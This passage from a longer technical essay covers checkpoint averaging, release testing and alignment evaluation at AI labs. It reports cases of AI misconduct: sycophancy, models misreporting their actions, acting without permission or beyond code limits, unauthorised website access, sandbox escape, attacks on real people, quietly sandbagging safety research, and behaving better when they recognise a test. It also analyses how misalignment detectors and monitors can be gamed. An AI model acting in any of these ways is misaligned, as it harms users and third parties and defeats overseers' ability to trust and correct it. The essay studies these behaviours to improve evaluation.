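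Early experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model showed no similar gain, and the developers used a single run for its middle stage of training. In the previous generation, OLMo 2, averaging also helped the larger model more. Averaging three runs of the 7B model raised its best mathematics score from 41.4 to 41.7, while averaging four runs of the 32B model raised its best score from 51.9 to 53.9. Larger models may benefit more, but this evidence comes from only one family of models.

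Merging separate runs also requires extra training unless the runs already exist. The Olmo 3 merge required two runs of 100 billion tokens each, so a fair comparison would be with one run of 200 billion. A soup made from an existing hyperparameter search needs no extra training, and neither does an average of checkpoints from one run.

These language-model results mostly come from benchmarks that the developers used while building their models. They are good evidence that merging improves scores on familiar tasks, but weak evidence that it makes a chat model more reliable with new kinds of users. The large OOD gains come from image classifiers and may not carry over to language models.

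### The Soofi S merge tests

Merging doesn't always produce a clearly better checkpoint. Soofi S is a German and English language model with about 30 billion parameters, developed by a German consortium. In *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*, Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report that they made 22 merges of late checkpoints but kept a single checkpoint, from step 1,056,000.

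They tried equal weights, weights that favour later checkpoints, and blends of only two checkpoints. The table compares the checkpoint they kept with two of the merges. Merge A averages 13 checkpoints equally, from the kept one to the end of a final stage of training. Merge B combines 16 checkpoints leading up to the kept one, weighting later ones more heavily.

| | Kept checkpoint | Merge A | Merge B |
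|---|---|---|---|
| English accuracy | 77.39% | 77.28% | 77.37% |
| German accuracy | 80.10% | 80.34% | 80.27% |
| English bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.4390 | 0.4396 | 0.4397 |
| German bits per byte (lower is better) | 0.3656 | 0.3637 | 0.3641 |
| Average rank (lower is better) | 9.25 | 3.00 | 6.75 |

A candidate's average rank is the mean of its positions on the four measures. Merge A had the best average rank, so the team would have chosen it if they had strictly applied the criterion they used to select their training data. They kept the single checkpoint because no merge was better on every measure and the gains in German came with small losses in English. They had also already started the next stage of training from that checkpoint.

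This requires a new candidate to be at least as good everywhere before it replaces the current choice. The rule is cautious, but it rejects a candidate for any loss in English, however large the gain in German, even though the model was built for both languages. Merge A has higher weighted accuracy than the kept checkpoint if German makes up more than about 31% of use. For merge B the threshold is about 11%, because its English accuracy is only 0.02 points lower than the kept checkpoint's.

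Still, the decision probably mattered little. The differences in accuracy are at most a quarter of a point, and the average rank exaggerates them because it ignores their size. Merge A was also the best of 21 merges with complete results, so some of its lead is probably luck. Luck may have raised the kept checkpoint's scores too, since the team had selected it earlier using the same benchmarks.

The training schedule may explain why the merges changed so little. By the time the team saved these checkpoints, the learning rate had fallen to about a hundredth of its peak, so averaging had little noise to remove. Lowering the learning rate to zero also gave no clear improvement.

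### Refusals, calibration and rare skills

An averaged model can match its source checkpoints on benchmarks and still behave differently from them. The best-documented difference is in calibration. Wortsman and colleagues compared an ensemble and a soup (a weight average) of 20 models that differed only in random seed, and found that the soup did not improve calibration as the ensemble did. A developer who replaces an ensemble with a soup to save computing power may keep the accuracy but get less reliable confidence estimates. Any temperature scaling should come after averaging, because a temperature fitted to one checkpoint may not suit the averaged model.

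Skills that only some of the checkpoints have are a bigger concern. *THaLLE-ThaiLLM* (2026), which describes small language models for finance and Thai, writes a merge as the shared base model plus a weighted sum of what each model learned:

W_merge = W_base + Σ λᵢ ΔWᵢ,

where ΔWᵢ is the change that training made to model i and the weights λᵢ add up to 1. If only one of five equally weighted models learned a skill, the merge contains one fifth of that model's change.

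Suppose five checkpoints each have a refusal score s for a rare kind of dangerous request, and each refuses with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). One checkpoint has learned to refuse and scores 4, so it refuses 98% of the time. The other four score −2 and refuse 12% of the time. If averaging the weights also averages the scores, the merged checkpoint scores −0.8 and refuses 31% of the time. If four checkpoints had learned to refuse and one had not, the merged checkpoint would refuse 94% of the time. Real networks aren't this simple, but the example shows how averaging can lose a behaviour that the best checkpoint had.

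WiSE-FT carries a related risk when the purpose of fine-tuning is to change behaviour. Moving halfway back to the original model may restore general knowledge that fine-tuning damaged, but it may also cause the model to answer requests that fine-tuning taught it to refuse. Choosing α by testing on ordinary questions would not reveal this.

The experiments in this section provide little evidence on how common such losses are. The image studies measured accuracy and, in one case, calibration. The Soofi S team compared its merges on four broad averages, which a rare skill would barely affect. Ettinger and colleagues tested the safety of their fine-tuned models, but a merged model's score can't by itself show whether merging raised or lowered it. Averaging could also make refusals more consistent if the differences between checkpoints are mostly noise.

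A developer can check whether a particular merge has weakened refusals or rare skills by testing both on the merge and on each checkpoint that went into it. This needs no training, and the test sets don't have to be very large. With 500 prompts that the model should refuse, a drop in the refusal rate from 98% to 94% would be more than three standard errors.

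## How AI companies choose the model they release

After ranking or averaging checkpoints, a developer has one or more release candidates, the checkpoints that go through final tests. Companies publish long reports, called system cards, on the models they release, and occasionally explain a release that went wrong. These documents describe the tests in detail but contain very little about the candidates that were rejected.

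### The tests before a release

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure in unusual detail. OpenAI published it after withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The table summarises how the company reviewed a candidate model at the time. In an A/B test, some users get the new model, others keep the old one, and the company compares their reactions.

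| Evidence | What it covered | Role in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Estimated how useful the model would be |
| Expert testing ("vibe checks") | How the model felt in conversation | Caught problems the other tests might miss |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Could block a launch |
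| Tests for hallucination and deception | False or dishonest answers | Mainly tracked progress |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage in a small group of users | Showed how users reacted |

The Olmo 3 team also used benchmarks and informal questions to choose between fine-tuned checkpoints. OpenAI also tests models with live users and sets safety thresholds. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further if a biochemistry score rose by 30% over the previous model. The score rose from 30.97% to 32.32%, which was below that threshold. Crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily stop a release. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as highly capable in biology and cybersecurity, and released it with extra safeguards.

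The company also decides which risks to test for. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported on 16 April that OpenAI would stop testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people, and would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring instead.

Companies often release models in stages. Nearly 200 partners tried GPT-5.5 before OpenAI offered it to paying subscribers. OpenAI kept testing GPT-5.6's safeguards during a preview period. GPT-6 Astra had to pass alignment tests before OpenAI used it internally, and only some staff could use it at first. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary by the analyst firm Futurum, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all restrict their most capable cybersecurity configurations to vetted users. Early access gives a company some real deployment data while a mistake would still do fairly little harm. But partners and security specialists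 aren't typical users, so their experience may not match everyone else's.

Outsiders mostly have to infer how a company picks between finalists. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) write in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a developer typically ends up with several variants that do well on different tasks but about equally well overall. A clear lead on a leaderboard can then tip the decision. Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which builds language models, so they probably know the situation first-hand, but their general description doesn't establish how any other company chose a particular model. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o covers the decision about whether to launch one update, but not how many other versions the company had considered or how they scored.

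### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in reinforcement learning. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

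Changes that pass separate tests can still encourage flattery when combined. Suppose, as an invented example, that a flattering answer loses 1 point on the main reward signal, and each of two changes adds 0.6 points. With either change alone, flattery still loses 0.4 points, so training discourages it. With both, it gains 0.2 points, so training encourages it. A developer therefore has to test the combined model even if each change passed its own test.

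In OpenAI's tests of the combined model, the offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behaviour, and users in the A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but none of its release tests measured it.

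OpenAI considered holding the update back on the testers' impressions alone, but launched it because of positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April it was clear that the model was misbehaving, and late that day OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

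Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule its expert testers. That is fair in hindsight, but the lesson for the next release is less clear, because the weight testers' doubts deserve depends on how often they find something slightly off. If they do so in most updates, their doubts about this one carried little information. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out fine.

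### Ratings as a substitute for long-run benefit

OpenAI wanted a model that was good for its users over time, but it measured whether they liked the answers. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April), OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

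The A/B test was also not fully independent of training, because it counted user ratings, which had helped train the model. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will probably do well on a test that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for people. Testing with more users would have made the result more precise but would not have fixed this problem.

Averages can also hide harm in rare conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations concern a serious personal decision, and the share of these in which the model encourages something harmful rises from 0.5% to 2%. Harmful conversations would then rise from 50 to 200 per million. In an A/B test with 100,000 conversations for each model, the company would expect about 5 harmful conversations with the old model and 20 with the new one, and many of those users might give a thumbs-up. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.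 If each had one conversation a week, the number of harmful conversations would rise from 25,000 to 100,000 a week.

Long-run benefit is hard to measure before a release because it takes time to appear. But OpenAI noticed the sycophancy within three days of starting the rollout, so a test for sycophancy would probably have caught it. The company said it was adding one. It also promised to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. For some releases, it planned an opt-in "alpha" phase before launch.

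### GPT-6.1 Astra, a more capable model that OpenAI shelved

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and Codex the following month (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, *Wall Street Journal*, 28 September 2026). The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model had become worse than its predecessor in two areas. It wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also went ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

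The model's gain in ability and its loss of restraint may have been related. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent, and OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence helps when a program crashes, but it is harmful when the model is blocked because it lacks permission.

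A test that counts only finished tasks can favor a model that ignores limits. Suppose 10 of 100 tasks require a permission that the user hasn't given. Model A finishes 80 of the other 90 and stops to ask on the 10. Model B finishes the same 80 and also gets around the missing permission in 8 cases, so it scores 88 to A's 80. A developer who ranked the two by completion alone would pick B, although B is no better at the work it is allowed to do.

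Jain said the version "didn't quite meet the bar", which sounds like the rule of setting minimum thresholds first and then ranking by quality. It is harder to establish where the bar was, because the statements reporters quoted give the direction of the changes but not their size.

Doing worse than its predecessor doesn't automatically stop a model's release. In replayed internal coding tasks, OpenAI found GPT-5.5 slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories. It more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, and took action when the user had only asked a question. Nearly all of this behaviour was minor, and the rate of serious cases (level 3 on a scale from 0 to 4) was 0.01% for both models. OpenAI released GPT-5.5. It also released GPT-6 Astra, although it had found that model's behaviour harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

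GPT-6.1 Astra may have been worse by a wider margin, or the same faults may have mattered more in a more capable model. Circumstances may also have played a part, since a week earlier OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that some agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation. Outsiders can't tell which of these explanations apply.

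The decision fits the promise OpenAI made after the GPT-4o episode. In April 2025, OpenAI used its deception tests mainly to track progress, but seventeen months later, poor results on deception helped stop a release. A failure on such tests is also easier to interpret than a pass, since a model may behave better when a prompt looks like a test. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) agrees with the decision but argues that a private company shouldn't be the one to make it.

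### Private variants on a public leaderboard

Some companies also test candidates on the public before naming them. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a user types a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into scores. On its scale, a model with score R_A beats one with score R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

so a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons.

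Singh and colleagues collected battles from Arena between January and March 2025 and tracked which anonymous models belonged to which company. They counted 10 private variants from Google and 27 from Meta. Meta's were all tested in March, shortly before it released its Llama 4 models. Arena's separate vision leaderboard had another 16 from Meta, bringing Meta's total to 43. The companies could then publish one model and withhold the other scores.

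As with checkpoints, the highest of many noisy scores is usually higher than the model's true score. Singh and colleagues simulated the size of this effect, but their figures conflict. Their summary gives a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from 20.

Arena replied that the simulation is not evidence about its leaderboard, because the result depends on how much the simulated models vary, and the researchers had chosen that amount arbitrarily. Arena estimates that picking the best of 50 variants after 3,000 votes raises the model's score by about 11 points, and that this gain disappears as new users vote on the released model.

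Arena's estimate is plausible. If 50 variants are equally good, the highest-scoring one will score about 2.25 standard errors too high on average, so a gain of 11 points implies a standard error of about 5 points. The gain is larger when each variant gets fewer votes. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 21 points. If those are 95% margins, the standard error is about 11 points, and the highest-scoring of 27 equally good variants would look roughly 20 points better than it is.

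Singh and colleagues also emphasise that the identical copies got different ranks, while Arena points out that the copies' margins of error overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. Both are right. The 17-point gap is only about 1.1 standard errors, but a company that publishes the higher score still gains four places until new votes arrive.

Real differences between variants remain after new votes remove the effect of luck. In a second test, Singh and colleagues submitted two versions of a larger Cohere model, both finalists in the company's internal tests. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models ranked between them. This gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so at least part of it is probably real. Arena thinks it is good if its votes help companies find their best models.

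Whether the winner is the best model depends on who will use it. The company is in effect using Arena's voters as a validation set, but these are people who compare chatbots on a website, and a hospital's or a bank's customers may want something else. Each private variant also brings the company more of the voters' prompts, which it may learn from. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

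Singh and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Arena data can raise scores on similar questions without helping much on other tasks. As they increased the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena objects that this result doesn't measure the effect on the real leaderboard, because ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses a language model as the judge.

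Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta but had no access to their final scores, so they can't show that Meta released the highest scorer, or that the Arena score determined its choice. Arena denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test as many variants as it has capacity for, that it published its policy in March 2024, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025.

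Willison was disappointed that Arena's first response skipped what he saw as the main problem, that companies can submit dozens of models and quietly retract all but the best. Arena then promised to mark some scores as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. By April 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, applied a similar label to every model it had tested anonymously before release. The new votes correct for a model being chosen because of a lucky score. But Arena still gives the results of anonymous tests only to the developer, so the public doesn't see how the losing candidates did.

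### When the tested model is not the released one

A leaderboard score can also belong to a different model from the one people download. In April 2025, Willison quoted Arena's operators as saying that the Llama 4 Maverick on their leaderboard was a version customised to appeal to human voters. They said Meta should have made this clearer, and added the publicly available version for comparison. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, a company that wants a score listed at launch through early access must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they differ.

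Most differences between tested and released models arise because outside testers need time and training often continues while they work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, and OpenAI published the system card on 23 April. The card states that the tested checkpoints "differ slightly from the deployed model" and that SecureBio plans to repeat its tests on the released one, but it doesn't say what changed.

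Companies sometimes deliberately give testers a checkpoint that differs from the model they release. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, received one checkpoint representative of the launch and another that refused fewer biological questions. A refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered correctly, so the second checkpoint is better for measuring dangerous knowledge. It can't be used to measure how often the released model refuses.

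The same model weights can give different test results under different settings. GPT-5.5 Pro is the same underlying model as GPT-5.5 but uses more parallel computation for each answer. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as strong evidence about Pro and tests Pro separately where it expects the setting to matter. GPT-5.5 scored 32.32% on a biochemistry test, and Pro scored 39.26%. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge, GPT-5.5 scored below the expert baseline of 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%.

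A model's name can refer to more than one version. When OpenAI compares a new model with older ones, it uses the latest versions of the older models, so their scores may differ from those at launch. The GPT-4o episode showed that the system prompt can change behaviour overnight without any change to the weights. Under Arena's April 2026 policy, a developer could choose the system prompt for a public model's test, and customers may use a different one.

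A company can also change its published account of a release. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra system card on 3 September 2026. On 22 September it corrected the model's scores on a set of health questions, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly, and added results on updated alignment tests. A week later it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents built on the same model. The original tests covered Astra's weights, but an agent that runs all day encounters situations that don't arise in a single conversation.

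### What would justify carrying results over

The simplest justification is that the weights, the system prompt, the tools and the amount of computation per answer are all unchanged. If any of these changed, the company needs evidence that the change didn't affect the behaviour in question.

Two checkpoints with similar benchmark scores can still behave differently, as D'Amour and colleagues' retrained image networks did. A few extra days of training could change how a model handles dangerous requests without changing its average scores. The content of the extra training gives some indication of what might have changed. More training on spreadsheets is unlikely to alter a model's knowledge of virology, but further training on refusals could easily change how it answers questions about viruses.

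A better approach is to repeat part of the original test on both checkpoints and compare them question by question. Suppose a tester scored the earlier checkpoint on 1,000 questions, and the company runs the same questions on the final one. The final checkpoint does better on 22 questions, worse on 18, and the same on the rest. It leads by 0.4 percentage points, with a standard error of about 0.6, so the 95% interval runs from about −0.8 to 1.6 points. If the company had decided beforehand that a change of up to two points in either direction was acceptable, it could reasonably apply the earlier checkpoint's result to the final one. The lack of a statistically significant difference would not be enough to justify this, because a very small test almost never finds one.

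A small repeat test will probably miss rare failures, so for severe risks, testers should repeat the full test on the released model, as SecureBio planned to do.

How close the original result was to a threshold also matters. GPT-5.5 improved by 1.35 points on the biochemistry test, far below the 30% jump that OpenAI had set as its trigger, so a slightly different checkpoint would almost certainly have led to the same conclusion. However, a small change in the model could reverse Pro's lead of 1.67 points over the expert baseline.

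## Using alignment tests to choose between candidates

An alignment test checks for behaviour the developer doesn't want, such as deceiving users, ignoring limits or resisting shutdown. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra when poor results on such tests outweighed a gain in ability. A developer can also use the results earlier, to decide which of several candidates to put forward. This makes a good choice more likely, but the chosen candidate's results become harder to interpret.

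### Training on a test, choosing with it and reporting it

Suppose a developer writes 400 scenarios in which an agent could finish its task faster by deleting a colleague's files. The developer could train on the scenarios and reward the model for leaving the files alone. It could instead keep the scenarios out of training, test every candidate on them, and pick the one that deletes files least often. Or it could choose a candidate on other grounds, test that candidate once on the scenarios, and publish the result.

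Only the last use gives a fair estimate of how often the released model deletes files in scenarios like these. The lowest rate among several candidates is usually partly due to luck. Training on the scenarios can distort the result much more, because the model may learn to behave well only in this kind of scenario.

Choosing between models applies weaker pressure than training on the test scenarios, because the developer can pick only from models that training has already produced. Suppose one run in 1,000 produces a model that behaves well on the scenarios and badly everywhere else. The chance that ten runs include such a model is at most 1%. Training on the scenarios can adjust a faulty model in thousands of small steps until the fault no longer appears on the test.

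### The 2025 debate about misalignment detectors

*Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025), a post on the Alignment Forum, makes this argument with an imaginary developer. Nine in ten of the developer's training ideas produce a misaligned model, which pursues aims the developer did not intend. The developer has a test that passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones, but a tiny change to the weights is enough to turn a fail into a pass.

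If the developer penalises failure during training, the post's best guess is that the final model is still only 10% likely to be aligned. Training would make the tiny change and leave the misalignment in place. Suppose the developer instead trains without the test, throws away any model that fails, and starts again with another random idea. The model that finally passes is then aligned with probability

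0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

The 50% follows from the assumptions, while the 10% depends on how training behaves in practice. The post concludes that training on a misalignment detector is doomed, but that using one to choose between models is a good idea. It adds that a weak detector helps little. If only 1% of models are aligned and they are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

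Real developers use the scores to decide what to change in the next run, and usually want the best score they can get, rather than drawing ideas at random until one passes. The post accepts that this can overfit to the test, but says the problem is much smaller in practice than with training. The ImageNet results support that view for image recognition, since a decade of reusing the test barely changed the ranking of the models. They are weaker evidence for alignment tests, because researchers could check the ImageNet models on new photographs with known labels, and nobody can label a model's hidden aims as reliably.

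A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, objects to dividing measures so sharply into those for training and those for validation. It argues that ordinary training objectives already contain many signals related to alignment, so every developer trains on some of them. It recommends training on some measures and holding others in reserve. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* also says that iterating, or even training, against detectors can be useful, and that this should work better the more robust the detector is.

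The disagreement is mostly about how easily a model can pass an alignment test without becoming better aligned. Training on the test makes sense if passing requires real improvement, but if a tiny change to the model is enough, training ruins the test and gains almost nothing. A developer can get some evidence about which is true by training a spare copy of the model against one detector, then checking whether other detectors have become worse at catching the misbehaviour that remains.

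OpenAI follows the cautious approach with its models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write before answering. It aims not to put strong training pressure directly on that text and regularly tests whether the text still helps a monitor detect misbehaviour.

### The number of attempts is evidence

Suppose one candidate in five is bad, meaning that it would seriously misbehave in deployment. A test catches 90% of bad candidates and wrongly fails 5% of good ones. If the candidates are independent, one that passes is bad with probability

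0.2 × 0.1 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 2.6%.

This holds however many other candidates failed first, because their failures carry no information about this one.

Candidates from one developer are rarely independent. Suppose a single cause, such as a badly designed reward, makes all of them bad with probability 20%, and otherwise all of them are good. The developer tests up to ten and releases the first that passes. If all ten are bad, the chance that at least one slips through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. If all are good, one is practically certain to pass. The released model is therefore bad with probability

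0.2 × 0.65 / (0.2 × 0.65 + 0.8) = 14%.

The 14% averages over every attempt on which a candidate might first pass. A developer who knows the actual number of attempts can be more precise:

| First candidate to pass | Chance it is bad, independent candidates | Chance it is bad, one shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| 2nd | 2.6% | 32% |
| 3rd | 2.6% | 90% |
| 4th | 2.6% | 99% |

If the candidates share a cause, two failures in a row happen 81% of the time when the candidates are bad and 0.25% of the time when they are good. After two failures, the developer should therefore look for the cause instead of testing a third candidate, even if it is unsure that the cause is shared. If the chance of a shared cause is 50%, a third candidate that passes after two failures still has a 31% chance of being bad.

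The example assumes that each bad candidate independently has a 10% chance of passing. If the test misses a fault because no scenario covers it, every candidate with that fault will pass, even on the first attempt. Retrying does no extra harm in that case, but an early pass is also less reassuring than it would be if the chances were independent.

A comment on the 2025 post raises the same issue about the post's independent training ideas. Alignment might be easy enough that many ideas work, or so hard that almost none do. The reply is that testing helps when some ideas work and others don't. Checkpoints from one run probably fit the shared-cause column better than candidates from separately designed recipes do.

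### Good scores after training on similar cases

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports the effects of training on cases that resemble the test. The test places Claude, Anthropic's model, in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. Most of the experiments used models whose pretraining had finished before Anthropic published the scenario, so they could not have read about it.

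The researchers generated thousands of similar dilemmas, kept the answers in which the model behaved well, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on them. They also tried a very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice.

| Extra training | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 3% |
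| The same, with about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users, 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The last two models look equally good on this test. But training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, while the model trained on advice did best overall on an older version of Anthropic's audit. A developer choosing by the dilemmas alone would have had no reason to prefer the model trained on advice.

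Kutasov and colleagues say that training on similar dilemmas is risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much in general. Anthropic did use such data for two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but the model still misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training data.

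The comparison used one company's training methods on small and medium-sized models, and it doesn't show that every test loses its value this way. Kutasov and colleagues think it makes sense to train directly on a narrow problem, such as a particular jailbreak, where the test covers nearly everything that matters, but the blackmail scenarios are a small sample of a much broader problem.

### Models that recognise a test

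An alignment test is most useful if a model behaves in it as it would in deployment, which is less likely if the model can tell tests from deployment. Suppose candidate A misbehaves in 10% of cases everywhere. Candidate B misbehaves in 20% of cases in deployment, but recognises 80% of test scenarios and behaves perfectly in those. B misbehaves in 4% of test scenarios and A in 10%, so the developer picks B and gets twice as much misbehaviour in deployment as with A.

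Passing the test is also weaker evidence than the earlier calculation suggests if candidates can recognise that they are being tested. Suppose bad candidates recognise the test half the time and behave well when they do. The test then catches only 45% of them, and an independent candidate that passes has a 13% chance of being bad instead of 2.6%. The developer may not notice, because good candidates still pass just as often.

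Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of episodes in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

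A model can consider that it may be in a test without acting on that possibility. Anthropic has tried to measure how the two are connected by having an investigator examine a model's internal signals and a judge rate what the investigator finds. cheema (2026) quotes the results in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The signals linked Mythos 5.2's awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether that awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

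The effect may be large for some models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested two Claude models on a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an added line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated less with or without the added line, but the line doubled the gap between the models from 23 to 46 points. With closer candidates, an effect like this could easily reverse their ranking. The result comes from one task and a few days of work, and peralice calls it very tentative. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 on a benchmark of such temptations, but elsewhere seemed to lie and exploit weak graders about as much.

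This makes improvements between models hard to interpret. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports results from a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Mythos 5.2 used outside files or credentials in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. Better training and better recognition of tests could each explain part of the drop. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (XenoSpectrum, 2026) reports that Anthropic and the British institute disagree over which explains why newer models behaved better after an incident with Mythos 5.

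Reading the chain of thought helps only if the model writes down its suspicion that it is being tested. According to 凤凰网's article, GPT-6 Astra, without writing any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for the previous best model tested. A model that can reason that much without writing could also recognise a test without mentioning it.

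### Why a failure still counts

The incident with Mythos 5 is a good reason to take a failure seriously even if the model thought the situation was fake. During one of the British institute's cybersecurity tests, the model tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

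Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. The model may also misclassify deployment as a test and behave the same way there. Failed tests can therefore help developers choose between candidates even when a pass is weak evidence of alignment.

Candidates differ in alignment as well as ability, and a developer who ignored alignment tests would be choosing by ability alone. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra sometimes did weaker work on safety research tasks without telling the user, and that the gap grew during reinforcement learning. An earlier checkpoint from that stage may therefore lack a fault that a later one has. Such a narrow fault would barely change the average score on an ordinary benchmark. To detect it, the developer would need to give each checkpoint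 pairs of similar tasks, with only one task in each pair presented as safety research, and compare the results.

A fault doesn't always grow in this way. Kutasov and colleagues gave four versions of a small Claude model different earlier training, then trained all four with reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. The versions with better alignment training kept their advantage. A developer choosing a checkpoint for further training can use alignment test results as a guide, but should repeat the tests after that training.

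In the worked example, testing up to ten candidates to choose one lowers the chance of releasing a bad model from 20% to 14%, even when all the candidates share one cause. Stopping after two failures would lower it further, to about 4.5%, but would sometimes leave nothing to release.

### Making the tests more informative

A separate audit of the chosen candidate can recover much of the lost certainty. If the audit has the same error rates as the first test and makes its mistakes independently, a pass lowers the chance that the candidate is bad from 14% to 1.7%. If the candidate was the third one tried, a pass still leaves a 47% chance that it is bad, down from 90%. An audit that covers different kinds of misbehaviour is more likely to make independent mistakes than one that rewords the same dilemmas. If the model recognises both the first test and the audit as tests, their mistakes will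 probably coincide.

**Fresh scenarios** reduce the chance that a candidate does well only because earlier training or selection fitted it to the test. The developer can have new scenarios written after fixing the list of candidates, and can vary details that shouldn't matter. In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often in a sabotage scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. A test that always used the name Claude would have made the model look safer than it was.

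Tests built from realistic inputs, such as production traffic, give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. The developer can also run the same scenarios with and without an obvious sign of testing, as peralice did, and reject a candidate whose behaviour changes sharply. This shows whether the candidate is sensitive to that sign, but the candidate may notice others.

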